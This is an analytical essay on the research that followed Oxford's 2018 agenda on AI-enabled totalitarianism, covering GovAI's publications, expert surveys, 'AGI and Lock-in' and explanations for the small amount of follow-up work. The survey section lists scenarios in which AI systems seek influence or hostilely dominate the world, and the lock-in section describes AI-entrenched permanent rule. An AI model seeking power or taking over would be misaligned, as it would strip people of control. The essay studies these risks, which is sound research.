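In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on the same 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over three rounds, participants could see each other's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts who assessed power centralization gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies continued as they were, and an 11% chance with practical, cost-effective countermeasures. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell further, from 17% to 7%. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included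 power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The 18% refers to catastrophic harm, which could mean authoritarian lock-in but also more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts were also assessing a broad category that includes unfair distribution, so the figure is not a forecast of dictatorship. The countermeasures were deliberately described in brief, and each expert may have imagined a different set. Judging from the figures, the experts still seem to take the risk seriously and doubt that ordinary measures would remove it.

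The experts assigned high responsibility for nearly all the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. For power centralization, these are also the groups most likely to cause the problem. One expert called it perhaps the most stubborn risk because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. A developer can reasonably be responsible for stopping terrorists from using its model, but someone else has to stop the developer from taking power.

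Regulators and courts could act as an outside check if they stayed independent of both the company and the government. Companies that supply computing power could also do so by cutting off a developer that broke the law, though the experts generally gave these suppliers comparatively little responsibility. Some of the largest suppliers also develop AI themselves, so they could not always act as an outside check.

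## How much research followed, 2018 to 2022

In 2018, Dafoe put robust totalitarianism first in a list of catastrophes. We can't infer how much the Oxford groups worked on it afterward from the fact that, by late 2025, experts considered power centralization one of the most worrying risks from AI. To measure the follow-up, suppose a work counts if its main subject is AI-enabled totalitarianism or power concentration and it builds on at least one of the four Oxford texts. The first condition excludes papers that mention dictators in passing, and the second excludes research that would probably have appeared anyway.

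### What GovAI published

Besides the four texts themselves, GovAI's annual reports for 2018 to 2021 list 68 different written works, ranging from newspaper articles to a doctoral thesis. This total excludes talks, podcasts, courses, newsletters and the separate lists of work by affiliates. The table sorts the 68 works by main subject, based on their titles and GovAI's summaries, so another reader might classify a few differently.

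| Main subject | Works |
|---|---|
| International security and rivalry between states | 13 |
| Laws, standards and institutions for AI | 12 |
| Misuse and responsible research | 8 |
| Surveys of the public and of experts | 7 |
| Growth, jobs and the distribution of wealth | 7 |
| China's AI strategy | 4 |
| Privacy and cryptography | 4 |
| Cooperation between AI systems and people | 3 |
| The future of democracy | 1 |
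| Other, mostly overviews and general work on existential risk | 9 |

"The Windfall Clause" is the only work that meets the rule. It qualifies because control over wealth is a form of power, and because it addresses how to share the gains from AI, a concern raised in the policy paper. No work on political control meets the rule, so none counts as follow-up research on robust totalitarianism.

Like totalitarianism, some other risks on Dafoe's list got little attention. None of the 68 works is mainly about value erosion, and GovAI left most of the technical work on alignment to others. War between great powers got much more attention, although at least five of the 13 works on international security are about conflict in general. Two of these general works argue that giving women the vote made democracies more peaceful.

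GovAI also published more on central authority as a remedy than as a danger. A 2019 paper discusses whether a single international organisation should govern AI. In a 2021 report, Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. According to GovAI's summary, they found that such radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world, which GovAI also lists, likewise considers central authority as a remedy.

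The rule covers GovAI much better than the rest of FHI, where Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk that discusses permanent dystopias among many other dangers. It leaves out unpublished work, such as several internal documents by Garfinkel on arguments about AI risk, which GovAI mentioned in 2019. It also leaves out events, such as the webinars GovAI held in 2020 with the political scientists Margaret Roberts, on what censorship means for AI, and Carles Boix, on technological change and the future of democratic capitalism.

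The rule also excludes parts of works on other subjects. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that FHI researchers wrote with many partners, discusses surveillance and propaganda as threats to political security. It came out in February 2018, six months before version 1.0 of the agenda, so it is better seen as a companion to the agenda than as follow-up. The count of zero therefore means that GovAI published nothing devoted to the subject, though people there may still have thought about it.

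### Privacy, China and public opinion

Garfinkel's work on privacy came closest to the agenda's concern with surveillance. In 2020 Garfinkel, Dafoe and three others set out a general theory of structured transparency, the idea of letting people use sensitive information for one purpose without enabling others. According to GovAI's summary, it has five components. A bank that wants to know whether a customer can repay a loan illustrates them:

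- **Input privacy** means that the bank never sees the customer's individual purchases.
- **Output privacy** means that it cannot work them out from the answer.
- **Input verification** confirms that the purchase records are genuine.
- **Output verification** confirms that the computer did the right calculation.
- **Flow governance** settles who can change these arrangements.

The last component matters most against a tyrant, because a government that controls it can authorise new uses however good the encryption is. The paper discusses how people might misuse such tools, but its examples are scientific research, energy management and credit scoring, where the people running the system usually have to obey a court.

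In a blog post from the same year, *The Case for Privacy Optimism*, Garfinkel distinguished social privacy, which protects people from family, friends and neighbours, from institutional privacy, which protects them from governments and companies. He argued that social privacy has grown over time and may continue to grow, which could make up for the decline in institutional privacy. This is a reasonable view of privacy as a whole, but it is less reassuring about totalitarianism, because a secret police force threatens institutional privacy. In 2021 Garfinkel also published a long report on cryptography, including speculative predictions about its political effects.

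Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) was one of GovAI's most widely reported publications. Ding compared China's AI plans with its earlier technology policies and built an index of countries' AI potential from factors such as hardware, data and skilled scientists. China scored about half as high as the United States, which suggested that talk of Chinese dominance was premature. The report also covers the implications for "social governance", safety, national security and the economy.

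The Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) describes the wider research programme to which this work belonged. The programme aimed to understand China's ambition to become an AI superpower, what people there thought about safety and cooperation, and the power dynamics inside the country. Ding's later publications on the list are about China's national interests, its influence on technical standards and how new technologies help countries to rise. They mostly treat China as a competitor or possible partner of other states. They offer useful background on whether AI would keep the Communist Party in power, but no direct answer.

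In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about AI, asking about automation at work, international cooperation, trust in the organisations that develop AI, and the importance of various problems. GovAI reported that an overwhelming majority thought AI needed careful management. Zhang then used three case studies, on police use of facial recognition, social media algorithms, and lethal autonomous weapons, to show that people disagreed about how to regulate AI.

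These three cases closely match the technologies in Dafoe's entry on robust totalitarianism, with only lie detection missing. But the research was about what Americans thought of the technologies, not what the technologies could do to American democracy. A later survey asked 524 machine-learning researchers for their views on ethics and governance.

In 2021 Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier published a list of research ideas for the field. It is in the last row of the table because it proposes research rather than carrying it out.

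### Garfinkel on the future of democracy

Garfinkel's *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), which GovAI lists among its forum posts, is the only work in the table about the fate of democracy. Garfinkel begins by pointing out that states have existed for about five thousand years, and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until democracy spread in the last two hundred. Many social trends have lasted for two centuries and then reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece.

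The second part of the argument uses a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They hold that elites resist democracy less when they have less to fear from voters and more to fear from revolt. Industrialisation gave elites less to fear from voters because a factory is harder to divide than an estate that peasants could share out, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also benefit when taxes pay for schools, because they need educated workers. Crowded cities and mass armies made revolt a greater threat.

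Garfinkel argues that full automation would undo these changes, for much the same reasons Dafoe gave a year later in the Handbook chapter. Garfinkel adds that elites would have more to lose from democracy, because a large class living on welfare might vote to take most of their wealth. Democracy may therefore belong to a "valley" between industrialisation and automation.

Garfinkel estimated about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies in a thousand years than today, if people and states still exist then. A commenter thought the figure should be closer to 50% until someone had checked how long social trends usually last. Garfinkel agreed that a database of such trends would be valuable, and wrote elsewhere in the discussion that nobody should take the 80% too seriously.

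Garfinkel's essay is the best candidate for follow-up on political control before 2022. Garfinkel thanks Dafoe for conversations about AI and politics, but the essay's theory comes from economics, not the agenda, so it meets at most the first condition of the rule. Its claim is also weaker than Dafoe's. A thousand years of ordinary dictators overthrowing each other would fit Garfinkel's forecast, even if no regime was total or robust.

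The argument did not lead to a research programme at the time. Five years later, von Knebel took up the same theme in a conference paper, *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), arguing that the unusual conditions that let modern democracies persist may not last.

### *AGI and Lock-in*

Dafoe's agenda never explained how a totalitarian regime could last more or less forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made the fullest attempt of these years to explain it in *AGI and Lock-in* (October 2022). They argued that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to keep an institution faithful to almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Lukas Finnveden, the lead author, did most of the work while on FHI's Research Scholars Programme.

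Until then, little research supported the idea. Holden Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy, a major funder of both Oxford groups. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he admitted that his own published case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report to support it. He could cite only some informal notes by Jess Riedel, which became part of the 2022 paper.

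Finnveden and colleagues divide the problem into three parts. First, the institution has to preserve its values. Later generations can argue about what a written constitution means, but a stored AI system, or a digital copy of a human mind, could judge cases that the founders never imagined. Computers can also detect and correct copying errors, and keeping copies in many places would protect against a local disaster.

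Second, the institution has to keep acting on those values. AI systems' aims might gradually change as they learn from their work. To guard against this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for important decisions and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also ask many systems and follow the majority, which works unless the same experience has corrupted most of them in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this part of the argument than about the other two.

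Third, the institution has to survive its enemies. The assumption here is that it already has unchallenged military and economic dominance. It could then watch everybody else closely enough to stop them from building terrible weapons, creating a rival power or escaping into space. A more advanced alien civilisation could still defeat it.

Their review of why past governments fell is especially relevant to robust totalitarianism. The causes include foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. They report two conflicting opinions on ageing. Bryan Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggested that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

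A calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose a dictator has a 10% chance each year of falling to a coup, revolt or invasion, and a 3% chance of dying. The average reign is about eight years. Eliminating death would extend it to only ten years, while eliminating coups, revolts and invasions would extend it to 33. Succession therefore matters most in regimes that are already secure against other threats, as the Soviet and Chinese parties were for decades. If AI gave rulers the protection against revolt that Dafoe described, succession would become the main obstacle to permanent rule, and *AGI and Lock-in* describes a way around it.

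Finnveden and colleagues argue that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution they could never change, but lock-in would not require a single decision. A dominant group could first secure its rule for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and decide later what to do with it. They also point out that if the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years and over 99% within five thousand.

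*AGI and Lock-in* does not quite meet the rule, because it is about making any values permanent. The same methods could protect elections or basic human rights, and the paper suggests that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values out. But it does more to justify the word "robust" than anything GovAI published on the subject. A generous count for 2018 to 2022 would come to three: this paper, the Windfall Clause and Garfinkel's essay.

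Clarke and Whittlestone's 2022 survey of the long-term impacts of AI also covers the subject only in part. It discusses science, cooperation, power, the way societies form beliefs, and values. In the part on power, they warn that a small group could use AI to subjugate everyone else for a long time. They distinguish a sudden takeover, like the Spanish conquest of the Americas, from a gradual one, in which machines replace labour and the owners of capital end up controlling the future. Four years after the agenda, they were still calling for future researchers to review which policies could prevent this, and suggested the Windfall Clause and wider ownership of companies and land as starting points.

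### A survey that did not offer human tyranny

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 researchers at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, including FHI, how AI was most likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Seventy-five replied, or 56%. They had to assume that such a catastrophe had happened and divide the probability between five scenarios and "other":

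- A single AI system hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Several AI systems accidentally learn in training to seek influence, and humans die out or lose all control.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- AI leads to a catastrophic war between humans, or makes one much worse.
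- Somebody intentionally misuses AI, outside such a war.

The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians. Nearly two-thirds gave at least three of the options 10% or less, but every option got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

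None of the options named domination by human beings. Clarke and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe included cases where humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential, so a permanent dictatorship would qualify. A respondent who feared a dictator could choose misuse, but one who feared a gradual, unplanned concentration of power would have had to choose "other".

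These answers therefore don't show how much probability the researchers gave to human tyranny. The average was at most 18% for misuse and 25% for "other", so the figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to around 40%, excluding tyrannies that result from war. The upper end is unlikely because misuse also includes terrorists with engineered viruses, and at least a few respondents used "other" for variations on the AI takeovers already listed.

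The choice of options is more informative. Clarke and two colleagues, who all knew the field well, chose the scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier discussions. They referred respondents to Dafoe's agenda for the details of the war scenario, but two years after its publication they did not regard robust totalitarianism as prominent enough for an option of its own. In the survey's acknowledgements, they thanked the GovAI team for comments.

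### Research elsewhere

Outside Oxford, the subject was attracting attention. The historian Yuval Noah Harari's essay on why technology favours tyranny appeared in October 2018, according to a comment on *Summary of Technology Favours Tyranny by Yuval Noah Harari*. Version 1.0 of the agenda had come out only two months earlier, so it is unlikely to have influenced the essay much. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, was tracking the spread of AI surveillance worldwide. In 2020, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright linked digital tools to longer-lasting dictatorships. Beraja, Kao and colleagues circulated a first version of their study of Chinese police and facial recognition in 2021.

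Economists and political scientists had studied the survival of autocracies for decades and had their own theories and data, so these researchers did not need Oxford's framing. Beraja and colleagues, for instance, asked whether autocracy and innovation can strengthen each other, a question about institutions and growth. They studied the effect on unrest and whether government contracts make the AI companies more innovative, and neither subject requires believing that a regime could last forever.

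The two kinds of research could have helped each other. The Oxford texts made a claim about permanence with almost no data. The empirical researchers had good data on a few years of local protests, but no reason to consider permanence.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argue that AI could make existential catastrophes more likely without ever reaching human-level intelligence, partly by changing who has power over whom. They adopt Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concept of structural risk and use Feldstein's findings as evidence that states are gaining power over their citizens. Neither worked at Oxford. Bucknall was at Uppsala University and did the research as an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam, and Dori-Hacohen was at the University of Connecticut.

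They also consider the balance of power among states and between states and companies. When Australia proposed in February 2021 to make online platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides eventually reached an agreement. The episode shows that a company can put serious pressure on a rich democracy, but also that the democracy could still bargain.

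The paper nearly meets the rule. It builds on two of Dafoe's texts, and its two main subjects are power and information security. But even this paper draws on the Oxford idea of structural risk rather than robust totalitarianism.

### What Oxford claimed as its achievements

British universities regularly have to show that their research has changed something outside academia. Oxford's philosophers submitted the case study *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance* for the 2021 national assessment. It covers work by FHI and GovAI up to the end of 2020.

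Most of the achievements come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The case study reports that it sold more than 250,000 copies and reached over seven million people. It also credits the book with helping to persuade Open Philanthropy to support work on the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million to that work since 2015. FHI researchers also gave evidence to two parliamentary committees. One then recommended a standing commission on AI. The other recommended more money for doctoral students and wanted grant applicants to show that they understood how others might misuse their research.

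The University of Oxford's case study cites six pieces of research, including the policy paper, the Windfall Clause and the 2018 report on malicious use. It cites neither Dafoe's agenda nor the article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Its main example of GovAI's work is the Windfall Clause, which is the only publication that meets the rule. The case study never mentions totalitarianism, dictatorship or surveillance.

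The omission is weak evidence about what the researchers cared about. The form allowed only six references and about 750 words on impact, and every claim needed proof that somebody outside the university had acted on the research. A warning about a future dictatorship could hardly meet that requirement, however seriously the researchers took it. The omission does suggest that by the end of 2020 Oxford could cite no law, company policy or grant that had resulted from the warning about totalitarianism.

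## Explanations for the small amount of follow-up

Nobody who worked at Oxford in those years appears to have published a direct account of why so little research on AI-enabled totalitarianism followed. Three participants have written or said relevant things. Sandberg wrote a history of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) that includes a few pages on AI governance, though he cautions that it is one member's perspective and neither complete nor unbiased. Dafoe gave a long interview in 2018 and another after moving to DeepMind. Garfinkel has written short notes for GovAI's annual reports. None of them discusses the lack of follow-up research, so every explanation below relies partly on inference, and a few rely on it almost entirely.

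A good explanation has to show why GovAI, a small group, published nothing devoted to AI-enabled totalitarianism between 2018 and 2021 but produced 13 works on international security and rivalry between states.

### Short timelines

The 2018 agenda contains an explicit reason to skip the subject. At the end of the introduction to domestic politics, Dafoe wrote that its questions are "generally less relevant to short timelines", such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving within ten years. He did not explain why, but presumably he thought that forms of government change slowly, so AGI would arrive before any trend in them could matter much. By that reasoning, someone who expected AGI by 2028 should have worked on something else.

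Dafoe's figures make this a weak reason for neglect. Respondents to the survey he cited gave AGI only about a 10% chance of arriving that soon. If studying domestic politics is worthwhile only when AGI arrives later, it loses a tenth of its value. Some people give early arrival extra weight because the world would have had less time to prepare. If they count those cases five times as heavily, the loss is about 36%, which would justify doing less of this work but would hardly justify doing none.

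The remark also applied to the whole section, which includes jobs, inequality and public opinion. If short timelines had put people off, they should have neglected those subjects too. But GovAI published seven works on growth, jobs and the distribution of wealth, and seven based on surveys, though the surveys of experts belong to another part of the agenda. In the 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe also said people obviously needed to start thinking urgently about surveillance and robotic repression, since existing AI was enough for both. These dangers could arrive before AGI, even if AGI came soon.

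### Three ways of picturing advanced AI

Many people at FHI worried more about machines taking power than about people using machines to take it. In the essay published on the Future of Humanity Institute's website in 2020, Dafoe distinguished three perspectives on advanced AI:

- The **superintelligence perspective** imagines one or a few AI agents with abilities vastly beyond those of humans. The main challenge is to keep them safe and under control.
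- The **ecology perspective** imagines a great variety of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. In Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, for instance, machine minds displace people from the economy and multiply until they live at subsistence level, but there is no single moment when a superintelligence takes over.
- The **general-purpose technology perspective** compares AI to steam power or electricity. Even mundane AI could change how armies, markets and governments work.

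Cheaper surveillance and repression belong to the last of these, and Dafoe listed robust totalitarianism among the dangers that are easier to see from the ecology and general-purpose technology perspectives. But he observed that people who worry most about existential risk often prioritise the superintelligence perspective. He thought this was probably because it describes "novel, concrete, and causally proximate" ways for humans to lose all power.

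Sandberg likewise recalls that FHI focused "mainly on risk purely from AI systems with no human maliciousness", with the 2018 report on malicious use as an exception. No participant has come closer to explaining the small amount of follow-up.

The superintelligence perspective may also have led researchers to see leading AI developers as organisations to assist. Dafoe wrote that on this view the priority is to find the groups most likely to build superintelligence and help them have the best culture, organisation and safety expertise. A researcher worried about tyranny would also want to know what those groups might do with an obedient superintelligence. Dafoe raised this question as part of what he called "constitution design", meaning how a developer should arrange control over a superintelligence and share its benefits. The Windfall Clause, by O'Keefe and colleagues, dealt with sharing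 the benefits, but control got much less attention.

All this describes FHI better than GovAI. Few of GovAI's publications were about misaligned superintelligence, so it cannot have crowded out work on dictatorship there. GovAI's largest subject was war between states, which, like dictatorship, is a danger that comes from human beings. Dafoe also argued against a narrow focus. He pointed out that policies to reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy, and wanted the field to study indirect causes of catastrophe in the same way. He compared a good research community to a metropolis with dense connections to social science and policymaking, "rather than an isolated island".

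### Researchers who studied war

Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that he began his doctoral research intending to study AI, probably its effects on labour, but great-power politics "distracted" him. His PhD and his early career at Yale focused on war and peace instead. The agenda reflects this background. It introduces international security with the words "potentially most importantly" and gives it about seven pages, but gives forms of government just over two. In the 2020 essay, Dafoe called international control of AI one of the most important subproblems in the field.

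His colleagues also wrote about what they knew. Ding studied China, Zhang ran surveys and Garfinkel wrote about cryptography. By 2020 Dafoe was also interested in how AI systems and people can learn to cooperate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which he wrote with researchers from DeepMind and elsewhere, comes first among the major publications in GovAI's report for that year.

Letting people follow their interests was a deliberate policy. When Wiblin asked for the most important question in the field, Dafoe declined to name one and advised people to find a part of the problem that suited their skills and background. The agenda's simplest rule of thumb was to begin with whatever questions "most grab you". Sandberg recalls that FHI as a whole gave little weight to plans and hierarchy. This probably made researchers enthusiastic, but it also meant that a subject nobody had a background in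 could go unstudied for years without anyone deciding to drop it.

In 2018, Dafoe suggested that newcomers could work on historical case studies, models of technology races, forecasting, moral philosophy, constitutional design or public opinion research. He said the list could go on, but his examples did not include surveillance or repression, which he had described as urgent a few minutes earlier.

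However, Dafoe had more relevant expertise than his work on war suggests. In the later interview with 80,000 Hours, he described his earlier research on how far technology determines the shape of society. One of his examples was close to the agenda's concern with repression: planners built the straight boulevards of Paris partly so that cavalry could move quickly to suppress riots. Scholars of war also often study political regimes, as in GovAI's two works on votes for women. But that research examines how the form of government affects war, while research on robust totalitarianism would have to explain the form of government itself. GovAI's researchers could probably have done this, but it was not the kind of question they were used to.

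### Leaving it to political scientists

The agenda also gives some support to a division of labour as an explanation. In its section on institutions, Dafoe advised the field to learn from political scientists and recruit them, "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". He also told researchers to favour questions that traditional research communities neglect, and political scientists had studied autocracy for decades.

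Sandberg describes a similar attitude at FHI. Its researchers recognised that many worthy topics might be best left to others. They liked to start work on a neglected subject, show that progress was possible, and move on once other people had taken it up.

GovAI may have left tyranny to political scientists, in which case one would expect them to have studied it and GovAI to have used their results. This happened to some extent. Outsiders did study AI and autocracy, and GovAI invited two political scientists to speak, but no outside field was an obvious place to study whether tyranny could become permanent. Dafoe said that almost all the political scientists he had spoken to thought the project worth pursuing, but that some branches of the discipline prefer statistics and experiments, which are hard to apply to the future.

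The agenda's wording also counts against this explanation. Its advice to recruit political scientists would have brought the subject into GovAI. That advice was about designing good institutions, whereas on repression and persuasion Dafoe directly called for research to map the trends and propose safeguards. He also noted that hardly anyone was applying political science to AI governance yet. The large outside literature may have made people more willing to accept the gap, but this is an inference about what they thought.

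### Research that does not end up on paper

Counting publications could also miss most of what GovAI was trying to do. In the 2020 essay, Dafoe contrasted two models of why research is valuable. On the product model, research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions, as vaccine research is for producing a vaccine. On the field-building model, most of the value comes from training people, building their expertise and credibility, and connecting them with each other and with decision-makers. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from these field-building benefits.

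Dafoe defended the estimate with the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, public opinion and the personalities of Truman, Stalin and others, so no one could have written a workable plan decades earlier. Dafoe thought any detailed plan for controlling AI would almost certainly fail for the same reason, so it was better to have knowledgeable people ready when the time came. He said he had learned a lot about international control that was hard to write down.

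Later recollections fit this model. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that GovAI had produced "great work and great people". He mentioned Jade Leung, who later led a team at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Safety Institute. In GovAI's annual report for 2023, Garfinkel wrote that the organisation had in many ways been preparing for that moment for years.

On this account, GovAI could have built up expertise on AI and dictatorship without publishing it. But the same reasoning applies to international control, and Zaidi and Dafoe still wrote a long report on that. Dafoe also thought that most people should concentrate on producing good research, because the other benefits are largely by-products of it. If so, researchers would not have become experts on dictatorship without working on it. The former colleagues he named in the later interview were prominent in AI safety,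 governance and economics, and he described none of them as a specialist in authoritarian rule.

### Hiring, contracts and the move out of Oxford

Hiring limited FHI more than money did. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, which Sandberg says was then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. FHI never spent a large part of it, because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then froze hiring in 2020. One administrator jokingly defined a unit of work, "the Oxford", as the 308 emails read and written to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it.

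Most of these obstacles would have reduced research on every subject, but one would have affected some subjects more than others. Sandberg writes that senior hires from disciplines outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". A senior scholar of authoritarian politics would usually belong to a politics department. GovAI would therefore have found it hard to follow Dafoe's advice about recruiting political scientists, although nobody has said that it tried and failed to hire such a scholar.

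Short contracts also made long projects harder. FHI generally hired people for two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them, so most would leave after one contract, often before they could follow up their first results.

In 2021 GovAI split from the Future of Humanity Institute, left Oxford and changed its director. Garfinkel wrote in the annual report for that year that managing these changes had been the "key priority". This took several months of work, particularly from the heads of policy, strategy and operations. Dafoe has since said that he left because he was already advising DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg informally and thought he could advise them better from inside the company.

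The timing of these institutional limits restricts how much they can explain. The agenda came out in August 2018, well before the hiring freeze, and Sandberg describes the years just before the pandemic as a high point for FHI. Someone who started a project then could have published it by 2021. Finnveden did most of the work on *AGI and Lock-in* at FHI despite the freeze, and FHI did not close until 2024, after the period covered here. Institutional limits help explain why GovAI could not cover everything, but they explain little about which subjects it left out.

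### Classification, ambivalence and caution

The evidence for the next three explanations is mostly circumstantial.

Tyranny fell between misuse and structural risk, which may partly explain why researchers overlooked it. But they did study topics in both categories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used nuclear instability as an example of structural risk, and GovAI still published on security. The report on malicious use covered surveillance and propaganda. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article also came out six months after the agenda, when some researchers had already chosen their subjects. The classification may have mattered more to people who entered the field later.

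Ambivalence about concentrated power is a little more plausible as an explanation. Someone who thinks humanity may need a strong central authority could be slow to study its dangers, and GovAI did publish more on central authority as a remedy than as a danger. But Dafoe openly stated the conflict between security and autonomy, and Bostrom discussed despotism in the same paper as the freedom tag. Ambivalence could just as easily have led to more research, since someone torn between two dangers has good reason to study both.

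The third possibility is political caution. Researchers who want governments and AI companies to listen may avoid describing them as future tyrants. Dafoe warned in 2018 that talking about an AI arms race could make one more likely, and praised a statement by Hassabis for describing the problem without being inflammatory. He also wanted experts to have "trusted access" to powerful people, and he was advising DeepMind's leaders while he ran GovAI.

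But Dafoe had also said publicly that autonomous weapons could help authoritarian regimes suppress their citizens, and the Windfall Clause report considered the risk of a company bribing judges. No participant has reported holding anything back, though this is only weak evidence against this explanation because people who censor themselves do not usually say so.

### Was everything neglected?

The gap may have no special cause. GovAI had almost a dozen people in 2018 and an agenda that ranged from forecasting to world government, so most of its questions were bound to go unanswered. According to the EA Forum's entry *Centre for the Governance of AI*, the group had received roughly $3.8 million from three funders by July 2022.

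The agenda has 20 numbered topics, counting each undivided section as one. If GovAI's 68 works had been distributed among them at random, each topic would have received 3.4 on average, and any given topic would have had about a 3% chance of receiving none. The topic that includes totalitarianism, forms of government, was not empty, so the 3% figure does not count against chance as an explanation. Garfinkel's essay on democracy belongs there, and GovAI's four works on privacy and cryptography arguably do too, which would bring the total to five, more than the average.

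The paragraph on repression and persuasion, which received no follow-up, makes up at most 1% of the agenda. A subject of that size would have had about an even chance of receiving none. The neglect of repression is therefore surprising only because Dafoe had put robust totalitarianism at the top of his list of catastrophic risks.

GovAI also neglected value erosion, another subject from the agenda. International control, which was on the agenda too, received much more attention. Zaidi and Dafoe's report on the 1946 plan for atomic energy took up a question from the agenda, and Toby Ord's *Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb* followed in 2022. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing page lists nine key papers on AI governance. Three are about technology races or the history of nuclear weapons, but none is mainly about dictatorship.

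The field's small size can explain why some subjects received no work, but not why others received so much. Suppose that each of GovAI's 13 works on international security could just as easily have been about tyranny. The chance that all 13 would be about security is then one in 8,192, or one in 256 without the five works about conflict in general. The real chance is higher, because someone who has written one paper on war is likely to write another. That tendency, however, supports the explanation from researchers' interests.

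If a shortage of people partly explains the small amount of follow-up, work on the subject should have increased as more people became available. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* later counted "a few dozen people" working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, more than GovAI's entire staff in 2018. However, few of them do this work full time, and the article still calls the problem very neglected.

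### Ranking the explanations

The following order reflects how good the evidence is and whether the explanation can account for GovAI's much greater output on international security.

| Rank | Explanation | Main evidence | Explains why security got more work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers' expertise and interests | Dafoe's own account and the pattern of publications | Yes |
| 2 | A tiny field | Staff numbers and other neglected subjects | No |
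| 3 | Institutional limits | Sandberg's account | Slightly, since hiring from other disciplines was hard |
| 4 | Priority to misaligned superintelligence | Remarks by Sandberg and Dafoe | No |
| 5 | Division of labour | Advice in the agenda; its effect is inferred | Partly |
| 6 | Field-building | Dafoe's 2020 essay; the unpublished expertise is inferred | No |
| 7 | Short timelines | One remark in the agenda | Partly, but not the work on jobs |
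| 8 | Ambivalence about concentrated power | Inferred from the texts | Partly |
| 9 | Classification of risks | Inferred | No |
| 10 | Political caution | Inferred from indirect remarks | No, since war is a sensitive subject too |

The order of the lower half of this ranking is uncertain, and frank interviews with a few former members could easily change it. The top is more secure, partly because researchers' interests matter much more in a tiny field. If one in ten suitable researchers cared most about dictatorship, a random group of nine would have about a 39% chance of including none of them, while a random group of a hundred would almost certainly include several. GovAI had nine core researchers in 2020. One more researcher with the right interest might have been enough to start a line of research on robust totalitarianism, just as Finnveden's interest in lock-in led to the fullest study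 of how a regime could last.

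## What later research on AI-enabled power grabs kept and added

Finnveden returned to the subject in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written with Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They asked how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country, even an established democracy. Three months earlier, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) had argued that people could lose control of their societies without anyone trying to take it. Hadshar drew on both for the 80,000 Hours article on extreme power concentration, which appeared in April 2025 and which she updated that December.

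The newer work assumes more capable AI than Dafoe thought necessary for totalitarianism. In his agenda, he warned that political changes could promote oppressive totalitarianism even before AI reached human level. Forethought concentrates on systems that beat top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said she would worry only about moderate concentration of power if AI never improved again. This research therefore mostly concerns a later and larger danger, and adds little about how police can use their existing cameras.

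### What became of the early mechanisms

Later research on AI-enabled power grabs made the need for soldiers' consent central to its theory. Dafoe gave the idea one sentence in 2018, about a dictator who no longer needs officers to agree to repression. Forethought applies it to taking power as well as keeping it, and to civil servants, engineers and election officials as well as soldiers.

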